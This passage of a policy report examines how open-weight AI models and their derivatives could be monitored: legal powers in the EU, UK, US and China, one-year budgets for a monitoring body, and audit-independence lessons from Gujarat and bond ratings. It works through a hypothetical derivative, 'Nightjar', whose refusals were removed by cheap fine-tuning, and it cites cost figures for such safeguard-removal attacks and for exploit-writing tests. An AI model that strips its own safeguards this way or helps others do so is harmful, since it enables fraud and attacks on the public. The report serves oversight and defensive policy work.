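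attempts. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If 5% of scams normally succeed and the warnings reduce this to 4%, *n* is about 6,700. The real trial would need more, because attempts against the same bank resemble one another. Large banks probably see enough scams for this to be feasible.

The watcher should test takedowns in a separate trial. It could list models that break a hub's rules and report them in random order over several months, comparing the models already reported with those not yet reported. It should immediately report anything involving child abuse or a serious attack, and leave it out of the trial. It would then count downloads and copies of each model on every major hub, since a count on one site would miss people who moved to a mirror. If total downloads fell by almost as much as downloads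 on the original hub, takedowns would be worth paying for. If downloads from mirrors replaced most of those lost, the watcher should spend the money on warning banks and businesses instead.

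## Who has the legal power to inspect, remove or charge

Anyone can download Nightjar and test it without a government's permission. The model's licence may limit testing, and criminal law forbids some tests, especially of image generators that might produce pictures of child abuse. Otherwise, a charity can examine a public model as freely as a regulator can. Legal power matters more for getting private information, such as a hub's account records or a developer's unpublished test results, and for making someone remove a model or pay for monitoring.

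The EU's AI Act gives a regulator some of these powers over models, although mainly over the companies that develop them.

### Which open models the AI Act covers

The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose models and bind the "provider", which develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Heron's training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so it qualifies. Some small image generators probably don't. The Commission based the threshold on the typical training compute of a model with a billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement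 on them.

A provider can be anywhere in the world. If a Chinese developer uploads its model to an American hub that Europeans can use, the developer is the provider, so the hub has none of a provider's duties for the models it stores.

Providers normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results, and give information to companies that build on the model. They also need a copyright policy, a public summary of their training data and, if they are outside the EU, a representative inside it. The provider of an open model can skip the documentation and the representative only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying, and the weights and basic technical information are public.

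A developer loses this exemption if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The exemption allows proportionate bans on dangerous uses, so Heron's developer can prohibit fraud. It can also verify users' identities for security, provided that it makes no money from their data.

The exemption removes the parts of the law that would be most useful to a monitor. Heron's developer doesn't have to keep its test results ready for officials or give them a European contact address. The developer's copyright policy and training summary wouldn't show how easily people can remove Heron's safeguards.

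The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the standard estimate, so it is probably just over the EU's threshold, but it is far below New York's. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. This makes sense for open models, whose safeguards may not last. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

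According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models, whether open-source or not, must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber attacks. The duty to track incidents comes closest to continuous monitoring, but the developer of an open model can report only the incidents it hears about.

### When a derivative gets its own provider

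Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Heron, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose that Nightjar's maker fine-tuned Heron on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times. The standard estimate gives

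6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations,

which is more than three million times below the threshold. Compressing or merging models involves little or no further training, so the people who do that would not reach it either. The Commission accepts that few modifications do at present.

A high threshold is sensible for a company that adapts Heron to summarise invoices and poses no new danger. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of the danger a change adds, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the Commission will judge each case separately. The Commission could therefore argue that removing Heron's refusals was a significant change, but it would have to explain why its own threshold didn't apply. The Act also covers only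 models that people supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so it may not cover a hobbyist who uploads one for free.

The original developer of a systemic-risk model probably keeps some responsibility for small changes. The Commission justifies its modification threshold partly by saying that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to Heron, which is well below the threshold for systemic risk.

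### From an expert alert to a fine

An observatory could bring its findings to the Commission's attention through a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* allows the panel to send the office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 votes if all 60 places are filled.

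The panel could use an observatory's evidence to send an alert about a powerful base model. The alert has to explain the panel's reasons and give a contact for the model's provider. An alert about Nightjar would be harder to write, because nobody knows who made it and its maker probably isn't a provider.

The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to. It can start by asking the provider for documents and other information (*Article 91*, European Commission). If the answers don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to the source code (Article 92, ai-act-law.eu). Even with an open model, it may need to see how the developer trained and tested the weights. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft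 procedural rules also covered inspection of hosting infrastructure.

*Article 93* then lets the Commission ask the provider to correct a breach or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask for measures to reduce that risk. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

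A developer could obey a withdrawal request just by taking down its own page for Heron. These powers apply to providers, so they don't let the Commission demand Hugging Face's download logs or tell the company to delist Nightjar. The Act also doesn't charge developers an annual fee that could pay for monitoring.

Ordinary victims have few ways to start this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties. Separate channels let companies that build products on a model complain about its provider and let insiders report anonymously. The travel company that runs its assistant on Heron could therefore complain about Heron's developer, but the bank that received the scam letters could not unless it had also built something on Heron.

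### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's powers to evaluate, restrict and fine took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office at the time, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including many of the base models behind today's derivatives, still have until August 2027 to comply.

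In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered developers' security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that Chinese companies were among the recipients. It said the 30 or so companies were answering questions about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links the requests they received to copyright. The Commission did not name any of the companies.

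The questions about monitoring could be useful even if they lead to no penalty, because any developers of open models who receive them will have to explain in writing how they monitor a model after release, which their technical reports rarely do. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself. None of these accounts describes a completed evaluation, a forced withdrawal or a fine under the new powers.

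A separate ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same day, the Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) does not mention any model hub among the recipients. It is unclear how far the ban covers a file of model weights on its own, because the ban applies to AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

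### What hubs must do under the Digital Services Act

The Commission sent those questions under the Digital Services Act, which also applies to model hubs. The Act covers companies that store content for users in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere. A hub must let anyone report illegal content and must handle the reports promptly. Once it knows that content is illegal, it must remove it or risk losing its protection from liability. Courts and other authorities can also order a hub to remove specific content or provide information about a user, if another law gives them that power.

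When a hub removes a model, it has to give the uploader its reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send those reasons to a public database that the Commission runs. A watcher might use the entries to learn about models that hubs removed before it could record them.

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store, so the EU could not use this law to make Hugging Face test every upload. But under Article 7, a hub doesn't lose its liability protection just because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. This removes part of the legal risk that might discourage hubs from testing models, though they would still have to act on any illegal model they found.

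An observatory could apply to a national regulator to become a "trusted flagger", an expert body whose reports platforms have to handle first. It would have to be independent of the platforms, so a grant from a hub could be a problem. The status also helps only with illegal content, and Nightjar probably isn't illegal.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay its supervision charge. They must also assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below the threshold for now, although the legal count includes visitors without accounts.

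### Britain, the American states and China

In 2025, *Beyond the Binary* noted that Britain had no law written for open-weight models, but it expected an AI bill that year. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced models. UK AISI therefore still has no power to demand information from a developer or a hub.

Britain has one law aimed directly at derivative models. Once in force, the Crime and Policing Act's offence of possessing a child-abuse image generator will cover someone who fine-tunes a small model at home for that purpose, although ministers can authorise testers to hold one. Its test is simpler than the AI Act's because it depends on what someone adapted the model to do, not on how much computing the adaptation took.

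The UK's Online Safety Act probably covers hubs too, since it applies to services where users share content. Ofcom can demand information from these services, fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and ask a court to block them. In July 2025 Civitai announced it would block British users because of the Act. But the Act mainly concerns illegal content and material that could harm children, so Ofcom would have little basis for acting against Nightjar.

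The US government exempted open weights from its voluntary pre-release reviews, but it has restricted closed models under export law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order would not affect weights already abroad or a Chinese company's releases.

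New York's RAISE Act covers developers that meet its revenue and computing thresholds, whether or not they publish their weights, so it can apply to open models from the largest companies. It doesn't cover Heron's developer or a hobbyist who makes a derivative, and it gives hubs no duties for the models they store. If Nvidia met both thresholds, it would have duties for its own models but not for other people's models on Hugging Face.

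The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Official approval could make an observatory's findings more credible, but certification under SB 813 was to be voluntary, and the stranger who made Nightjar would not seek it.

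China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* says they focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing advanced models. They govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they can affect a derivative that a company offers there. Chinese hubs such as ModelScope also have to follow Chinese content laws. The 2023 rules do little about how foreigners use a Chinese model. The first two versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and 2025, were guidance and carried no penalties. If the third version takes the same form, it can influence developers and hubs but gives nobody the power to demand records, remove a model or charge a fee.

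### A Chinese model on an American hub, used in Germany

Suppose Heron's developer is Chinese. The stranger who turned Heron into Nightjar uploaded Nightjar to Hugging Face under a false name, and a fraudster in Germany is using it to write to a German bank's customers.

German prosecutors have the best chance of getting records. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let them order a user's account details directly from an online service's representative in another EU country. The service normally has ten days to answer. But the order must relate to a specific criminal case, so prosecutors could not use it to collect a year of download logs for a watcher. The account details might also include only a disposable email address.

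The Commission could ask Heron's developer about Heron. But if Heron qualifies for the open-source exemption, the developer may not have the documents the Commission wants, and it has no representative in the EU to receive the request. The Commission would also have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no European business.

Getting Nightjar removed is harder than getting the account details. A German court could order Hugging Face to remove the model only if it broke a law. Germany's criminal code bans the distribution of programs whose purpose is to break into computers, but the country's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the ban does not cover a program merely because it can be used that way. A general model with no refusals would therefore probably stay legal, while one that its maker advertised as a hacking tool might not. American authorities can reach Hugging Face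 more easily, but they too could order a removal only if Nightjar had broken a law.

Hugging Face could remove Nightjar the same day under its own terms, without deciding whether the model was illegal. If it refused, neither Germany nor the Commission would have a clear way to compel it.

No government could currently charge anyone a fee for monitoring Nightjar. The AI Act allows fines but not fees, Hugging Face is probably too small for the charge on large platforms, and Heron's developer is too small for New York's law.

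The Commission would have more power if training Heron had taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer would then need a European representative and would have to assess the risk that people would remove Heron's safeguards. The Commission could evaluate Heron and ask the developer to withdraw it. Nightjar would still be on Hugging Face, because its maker would still not count as a provider.

### What each candidate could do

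Several candidates could get some of what they need through contracts. An insurer can make its customers disclose which models they run, and a hub can write new duties into its terms. A developer can forbid misuse in its licence, but this gives it little practical control. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

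| Candidate | Private records | Removal | Power to charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AISI and CAISSI have to ask; the EU's AI Office can demand them from developers | The Commission can require a developer to withdraw its own model | None over developers at present |
| Hub operators | Hold their own | Can delist models from their own sites | Can charge users under their terms |
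| Developers | Hold their own, but not the hub's | Can take down their own pages | Can charge for a licence, but lose the EU exemption |
| Insurers | Can require them from customers | Can require customers to stop using a model | Can include the cost in premiums |
| Observatories | Have to ask | Can report models, with priority if they are trusted flaggers and the model is illegal | None, beyond voluntary subscriptions |

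The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to obtain data from very large platforms. Extending that right to model hubs with fewer than 45 million users would be a fairly small change in the law, and it could help an observatory more than a new power to ban models. The observatory could then ask for old download records and details of deleted models without first showing that any model was illegal. It would probably have to remove users' personal details before publishing anything, and somebody would have to pay for handling the data securely.

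## What the work would cost, and whether the watcher could stay independent

Nobody seems to have published a budget for monitoring open models, but evaluators have published the cost of individual tests, which allows a rough estimate. The estimate below covers one year for a small monitor and a large one. The small monitor follows only Hugging Face and tests the uploads that look most worrying. The large one follows five hubs and briefly tests every new upload to Hugging Face. Pay, staff numbers, storage prices and chip rental are assumptions, in round numbers so that they are easy to change.

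### An estimate for one year

Collecting data every day is cheap because download counts and model pages take up little space. Most of the cost comes from keeping copies of models that may later disappear. At 15 gigabytes each, 10,000 models fill 150 terabytes, which would cost $36,000 a year to store at $20 per terabyte a month. The small monitor keeps 10,000 models and spends $40,000 on collection altogether, while the large one keeps 50,000 and spends $200,000.

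To screen a new derivative, the watcher compares its weights with those of known base models and then sends it a few dozen harmful requests. Companies rarely host a model as obscure as Nightjar, so the watcher has to rent a chip and load the model itself. Renting the chip for 40 minutes at $3 an hour costs $2. The small monitor screens 50 uploads a day, and the large monitor screens every upload, assumed to be 2,000 a day. For comparison, Hugging Face's old leaderboard tested about 15 models a day, based on the total of 11,000 in two years that Clémentine Fourrier, a researcher at the company, gives on her website.

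A full retest of a base model is much more expensive, and the price depends on what goes into it:

- Standard sets of questions cost very little. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment, puts the cost of the whole test at $2.07 for GLM-5 and $3.73 for GLM-5.1. Nine tests of that size would cost about $35.
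- Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network cost just under $500 with GLM-5.2.
- Writing real attacks costs more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.
- Estimates for removing a model's safeguards vary. Casper and colleagues put a fine-tuning attack at tens of dollars, while *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts it at a few hundred.

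Suppose a full retest consists of the nine sets of questions, ten attempts at the network, five attack-writing tasks and 20 tampered versions at $100 each, with the questions repeated on every version. This costs about $8,200, or $10,000 with an allowance for failed runs. The small monitor retests 10 base models twice a year, and the large one retests 40 four times a year.

| Item | Small monitor | Large monitor |
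|---|---|---|
| Daily collection and storage | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Screening, at $2 a model | $37,000 (50 a day) | $1.5 million (2,000 a day) |
| Full retests, at $10,000 each | $200,000 (20 a year) | $1.6 million (160 a year) |
| Staff, at $200,000 a person | $1.6 million (8 people) | $8 million (40 people) |
| Total | $1.9 million | $11.3 million |

The $200,000 per person includes pay, pensions, offices and management. The Internet Watch Foundation's total income is only about £94,000 per employee, but people who can test AI models for dangerous skills probably earn more than image analysts, because AI companies also want to hire them.

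Staff account for 85% of the small budget and 71% of the large one, so the number of staff and what each one costs matter more than any other item in the table. Doubling staff costs would add $8 million to the large budget. Doubling the price of a full retest would add $1.6 million, and doubling the price of screening $1.5 million.

The number of staff depends on how often the screening test flags an upload. If it flags 5% of the large monitor's 730,000 uploads a year and a person takes 15 minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 9,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. If it flags 20%, the monitor needs 23 people and the budget rises by $3.4 million. Making the screening test more accurate could therefore save far more money than making it cheaper.

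Giving derivatives the full test would change the cost far more than any of these changes. At $10,000 each, testing every new upload to Hugging Face would cost $7.3 billion a year. Testing 1% of them would cost $73 million, more than six times the large monitor's whole budget.

### Choosing which models get a full test

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most testing methods suit closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. They propose four approaches to "proportional" evaluation of open models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A watcher therefore can't assume that a developer has already done the expensive part of the work.

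A related paper, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), defines a proportionate test more exactly. The test has to be effective enough to be worth running, and no equally effective test should be less burdensome. Among the tests that meet both conditions, the evaluator picks the one whose effectiveness best justifies its burden. The paper recommends starting with light tests and moving to heavier ones if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk, or if the model scores too high for the test to measure it.

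For Heron, this would mean fully retesting the base model, including the 20 tampered versions, then running a $2 screening test on each of the 141 derivatives. The screening test shows that Nightjar has lost its refusals. That alone doesn't justify a $10,000 full test, because the tampered versions of Heron had lost theirs too, and the watcher already knows what they could do. Nightjar should get the full test if it writes better attack code than any of those versions, if its downloads suddenly rise, or if police find it on a suspect's laptop.

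Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a new model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. Models that match it would get standard tests. They reason that a model adds little risk if it only helps people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools.

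This rule works well for new capabilities but badly for dividing the whole budget. Open models usually trail closed ones, so hardly any would qualify for continuous monitoring under it, and the small image generators that offenders prefer never would. Open models also lack a safeguard that the more capable closed models have, which is that the developer can close a fraudster's account. A watcher should probably reserve some of its full tests for models near the frontier and assign the rest according to how widely people use each model and how much harm they report from it.

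*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* acknowledges that measuring an evaluation's value and weighing it against its burden is still an open problem. A monitor could partly address this by giving the full test to a random sample of derivatives that passed the screen, to learn how often the screen misses something. A hundred such tests would cost $1 million, and even if none of them found a dangerous model, the true share of dangerous models among the derivatives that passed could still be about 3%, or 22,000 uploads a year. The large monitor could occasionally afford a check on that scale, but the small one could afford only a few dozen cheaper tests and would know less about what it misses.

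### Who could keep paying

Most of the candidates could afford the small monitor for a year, which costs slightly less than the $1.96 million grant that supported Epoch AI in 2022. Seven insurers could fund it with subscriptions of $300,000 each, but the large monitor would need 38. A levy on large developers, including closed ones, could pay for most of the large monitor. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, free computing from Nvidia would save at most about $3 million of the large monitor's $11.3 million cost, because most of the money goes on people.

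Continuing to pay is harder. The US government nearly stopped funding Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the best-known list of software flaws, even though security teams all over the world depend on it. CVE dates from 1999 and gives every publicly known flaw its own number, so that different companies and their security tools can tell when they are dealing with the same one. A model monitor would keep a similar inventory. MITRE, a non-profit, runs CVE with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

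In April 2025 a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the programme's board that government funding would expire on April 16, according to eSecurity Planet's *Funding Crisis Averted*. After an outcry, CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The Record reported that the $57.8 million contract had included an option to continue until March 16, 2026, so CISA could have extended it weeks earlier.

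The scare prompted a group to set up the CVE Foundation, which aims to protect the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence", as Security Magazine's *MITRE support extended 11 more months, yet uncertainty remains* (2025) reports. CISA later promised to fund MITRE beyond the 11 months. But even the programme's board could not see what the new contract contained, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, so outsiders could not tell when the next deadline would come.

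In June 2026, a plan emerged in Congress to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law for a model monitor could guarantee its budget and its duty to keep records while leaving the choice of tests to its staff, since the tests will need to change every few months.

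The programme now has secure funding but still struggles with volume. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that it had published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September and expected 96,000 by the end of the year, partly because AI is helping people find flaws. In September CISA proposed putting the quality of records ahead of their number. Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) found experts sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures it would need to show improvement. A model monitor on a fixed grant would have the same problem. If uploads to Hugging Face doubled, the large monitor would either need another $1.5 million for screening and more people to check the extra flags, or have to test a smaller share of them.

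The CVE list survived because so many people already relied on it. A new model monitor would have few users in its early years and couldn't count on a similar outcry if its funding were at risk. It would be safer with a contract that requires the funder to decide on renewal a year before the money runs out. It could also protect the inventory with a separate endowment. Two people and the small monitor's collection budget cost $440,000 a year, which $11 million could provide at a 4% payout.

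### Why Hugging Face closed its leaderboard

Popularity doesn't guarantee that a company will keep testing models, either. Hugging Face started its Open LLM Leaderboard after some of its researchers tried to compare published models and found the scores nearly impossible to reproduce. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same order. More than 2 million people visited it in ten months, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a Hugging Face post about an earlier overhaul. Scores had levelled off by then, so the leaderboard was becoming less useful for telling good models apart.

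The company retired it in March 2025. A user called burtenshaw announced this in a post on the site on March 14 and recommended several leaderboards that other groups maintained. Burtenshaw described this as more sustainable, because many groups would "share the load" instead of relying on one company to evaluate everything. Burtenshaw didn't mention money, but someone who replied pointed out that testing big models "does take resources and costs" and suggested a paid leaderboard for them.

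In the same replies, users complained that the alternatives covered only models from established developers, whereas the old leaderboard had let hobbyists compare their own models with everyone else's. One angry thread is weak evidence about users in general, but the complaint matters for monitoring. When many groups share the work, each picks the models that interest it, so Nightjar is monitored only if one of them chooses it. Dominguez reports in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* that Hugging Face has since launched Community Evals, which automatically collects results from models' own pages, but Nightjar's uploader is unlikely to post safety test results there.

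A hub that agreed to monitor derivatives could lose interest in the same way and would not have to explain why. A funder could reduce this risk by paying the hub under a multi-year contract that required it to hand over the data and testing software if it stopped monitoring.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A watcher with secure funding might still shade its results to please its funder. There is little direct evidence of this from AI, partly because so much testing involves no outside watcher. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, but only four of them are binding and require an evaluation. Two of those four, in the EU and South Korea, apply to a model's developer. Developers most often assess themselves. Other industries have used paid inspectors for much longer.

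The best experiment comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with some of the country's most polluted industrial areas. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price, about 24,000 rupees, was too low to cover proper measurements at most plants, so auditors apparently skipped some.

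Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
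- They had engineers from independent colleges return unannounced and repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. This suggests the difference came from the incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest firms.

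Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

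The result on false reports should apply fairly well to AI tests that a developer buys. A company that tests Heron for its developer, and hopes to test the next model too, has the same reason to be lenient that an auditor in Gujarat has. Rechecking should be easier for AI tests, because a second laboratory can download Heron's weights and repeat the test on the same model months later, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

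But a recheck catches only some kinds of leniency. In Gujarat, everyone measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. An AI tester who wants a reassuring result can get one without inventing a number, by choosing weak prompts or giving the model too little time. A second laboratory following the same instructions would get the same misleading result, so the recheckers would need freedom to test the model more thoroughly than the original tester did.

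The fall in pollution is less likely to be repeated with open AI models. It depended on a plant with an owner, a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that punished the worst offenders. Nightjar has no known maker, and no similar limit applies to it. Random assignment would also be harder. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and some of those already work for the leading developers.

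### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Researchers can therefore compare the ratings the two companies gave the same bonds during the four years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors.

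*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where S&P could expect higher fees or the issuer's credit was poor. A general improvement in the economy is unlikely to explain the change, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

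S&P's higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more private information. He found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. On this reading, S&P may have raised its ratings because the additional information it received was sometimes favorable.

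Both explanations could be true, since an agency could learn more from paying clients and still rate the most valuable ones too generously. But Bonsall's account doesn't easily explain the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, because it isn't obvious why private information should be favorable mainly for issuers with poor credit or large fees to pay. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

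Both findings matter for AI. A tester who works with Heron's developer can see records that outsiders can't, and might test better as a result. But the tester would be most tempted to be lenient when a large client's model did badly, which is when an honest report matters most. Requiring developers to share information with a tester paid by someone else seems better than losing the information. The ratings evidence is less relevant to derivatives, because the stranger who made Nightjar isn't a paying client. A watcher testing Nightjar is more likely to worry about offending the hub that stores it or the developer of the model it's based on.

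### Terms that would protect a watcher

Five safeguards follow from this evidence. If contributors pool their money and can't withdraw early, no single company can cut the watcher's income after a bad report. If a third party assigns the work, testers have no reason to build a reputation for leniency. Terms fixed for several years would prevent the kind of deadline that threatened the CVE list. If a separate laboratory rechecks the results, testers who file false reports risk being caught. The evidence for a right to publish is less direct, but in Gujarat the auditors' reports went to the regulator whether or not the plant's owners liked them. No regulator is set to receive a report on Nightjar, so banks and hosting companies need to be able to read it themselves.

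Rechecks are surprisingly cheap. If another laboratory repeats 20% of the tests, chosen at random, the chance of rechecking at least one of *k* false reports is

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

or 67% for five false reports and 89% for ten. Repeating 20% of the large monitor's full retests would take 32 tests and add $320,000, less than 3% of its budget, plus the staff time. The watcher would have to publish its settings, which evaluators often fail to do. EvalEval, a project that collects published AI test results, reports that 78% leave out at least one detail of the set-up, most often the maximum length of the model's answers.

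The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include the testing organisation METR and the research institute RAND, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The European AI Office has endorsed the main provisions of those conditions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse could collect the pooled money and assign the tests, but its board would then need protection from the companies that paid into it.

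What each safeguard would demand differs from one candidate to another:

| Candidate | Pooled money | Assignment by a third party | Fixed terms | Rechecks | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Share costs with other governments | Let an outside panel choose some of the models | Get a budget for several years, in law | Let another country's institute repeat a sample | Release everything that isn't secret by a set date |
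| Hub operators | Join a fund with other hubs | Let the watcher choose which uploads to test | Sign a contract that also binds a new owner | Keep removed models for retesting | Give up any veto over results |
| Developers | Pay a levy or a shared fund | Accept a tester they did not choose | Pay before seeing the results | Give a second tester the same information | Promise not to sue over honest findings |
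| Insurers | Fund a joint institute | Let the institute choose its own tests | Subscribe for several years | Share claims, to check ratings against losses | Let competitors read the warnings |
| Observatories | Find several donors with different interests | Choose models by a public rule, not a donor's wishes | Endow the inventory | Publish data, software and settings | Refuse grants that need approval of findings |

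Hubs and developers would give up the most, because they would be paying for reports they could neither shape nor stop. A government institute could easily accept most of the terms, but legislators would have to approve a guaranteed budget, and its partner agencies may resist a publication deadline. Insurers already have a working example in the car industry's testing institute. An observatory could adopt the last two safeguards now at little cost, but would find the first much harder because so few donors fund this kind of work.
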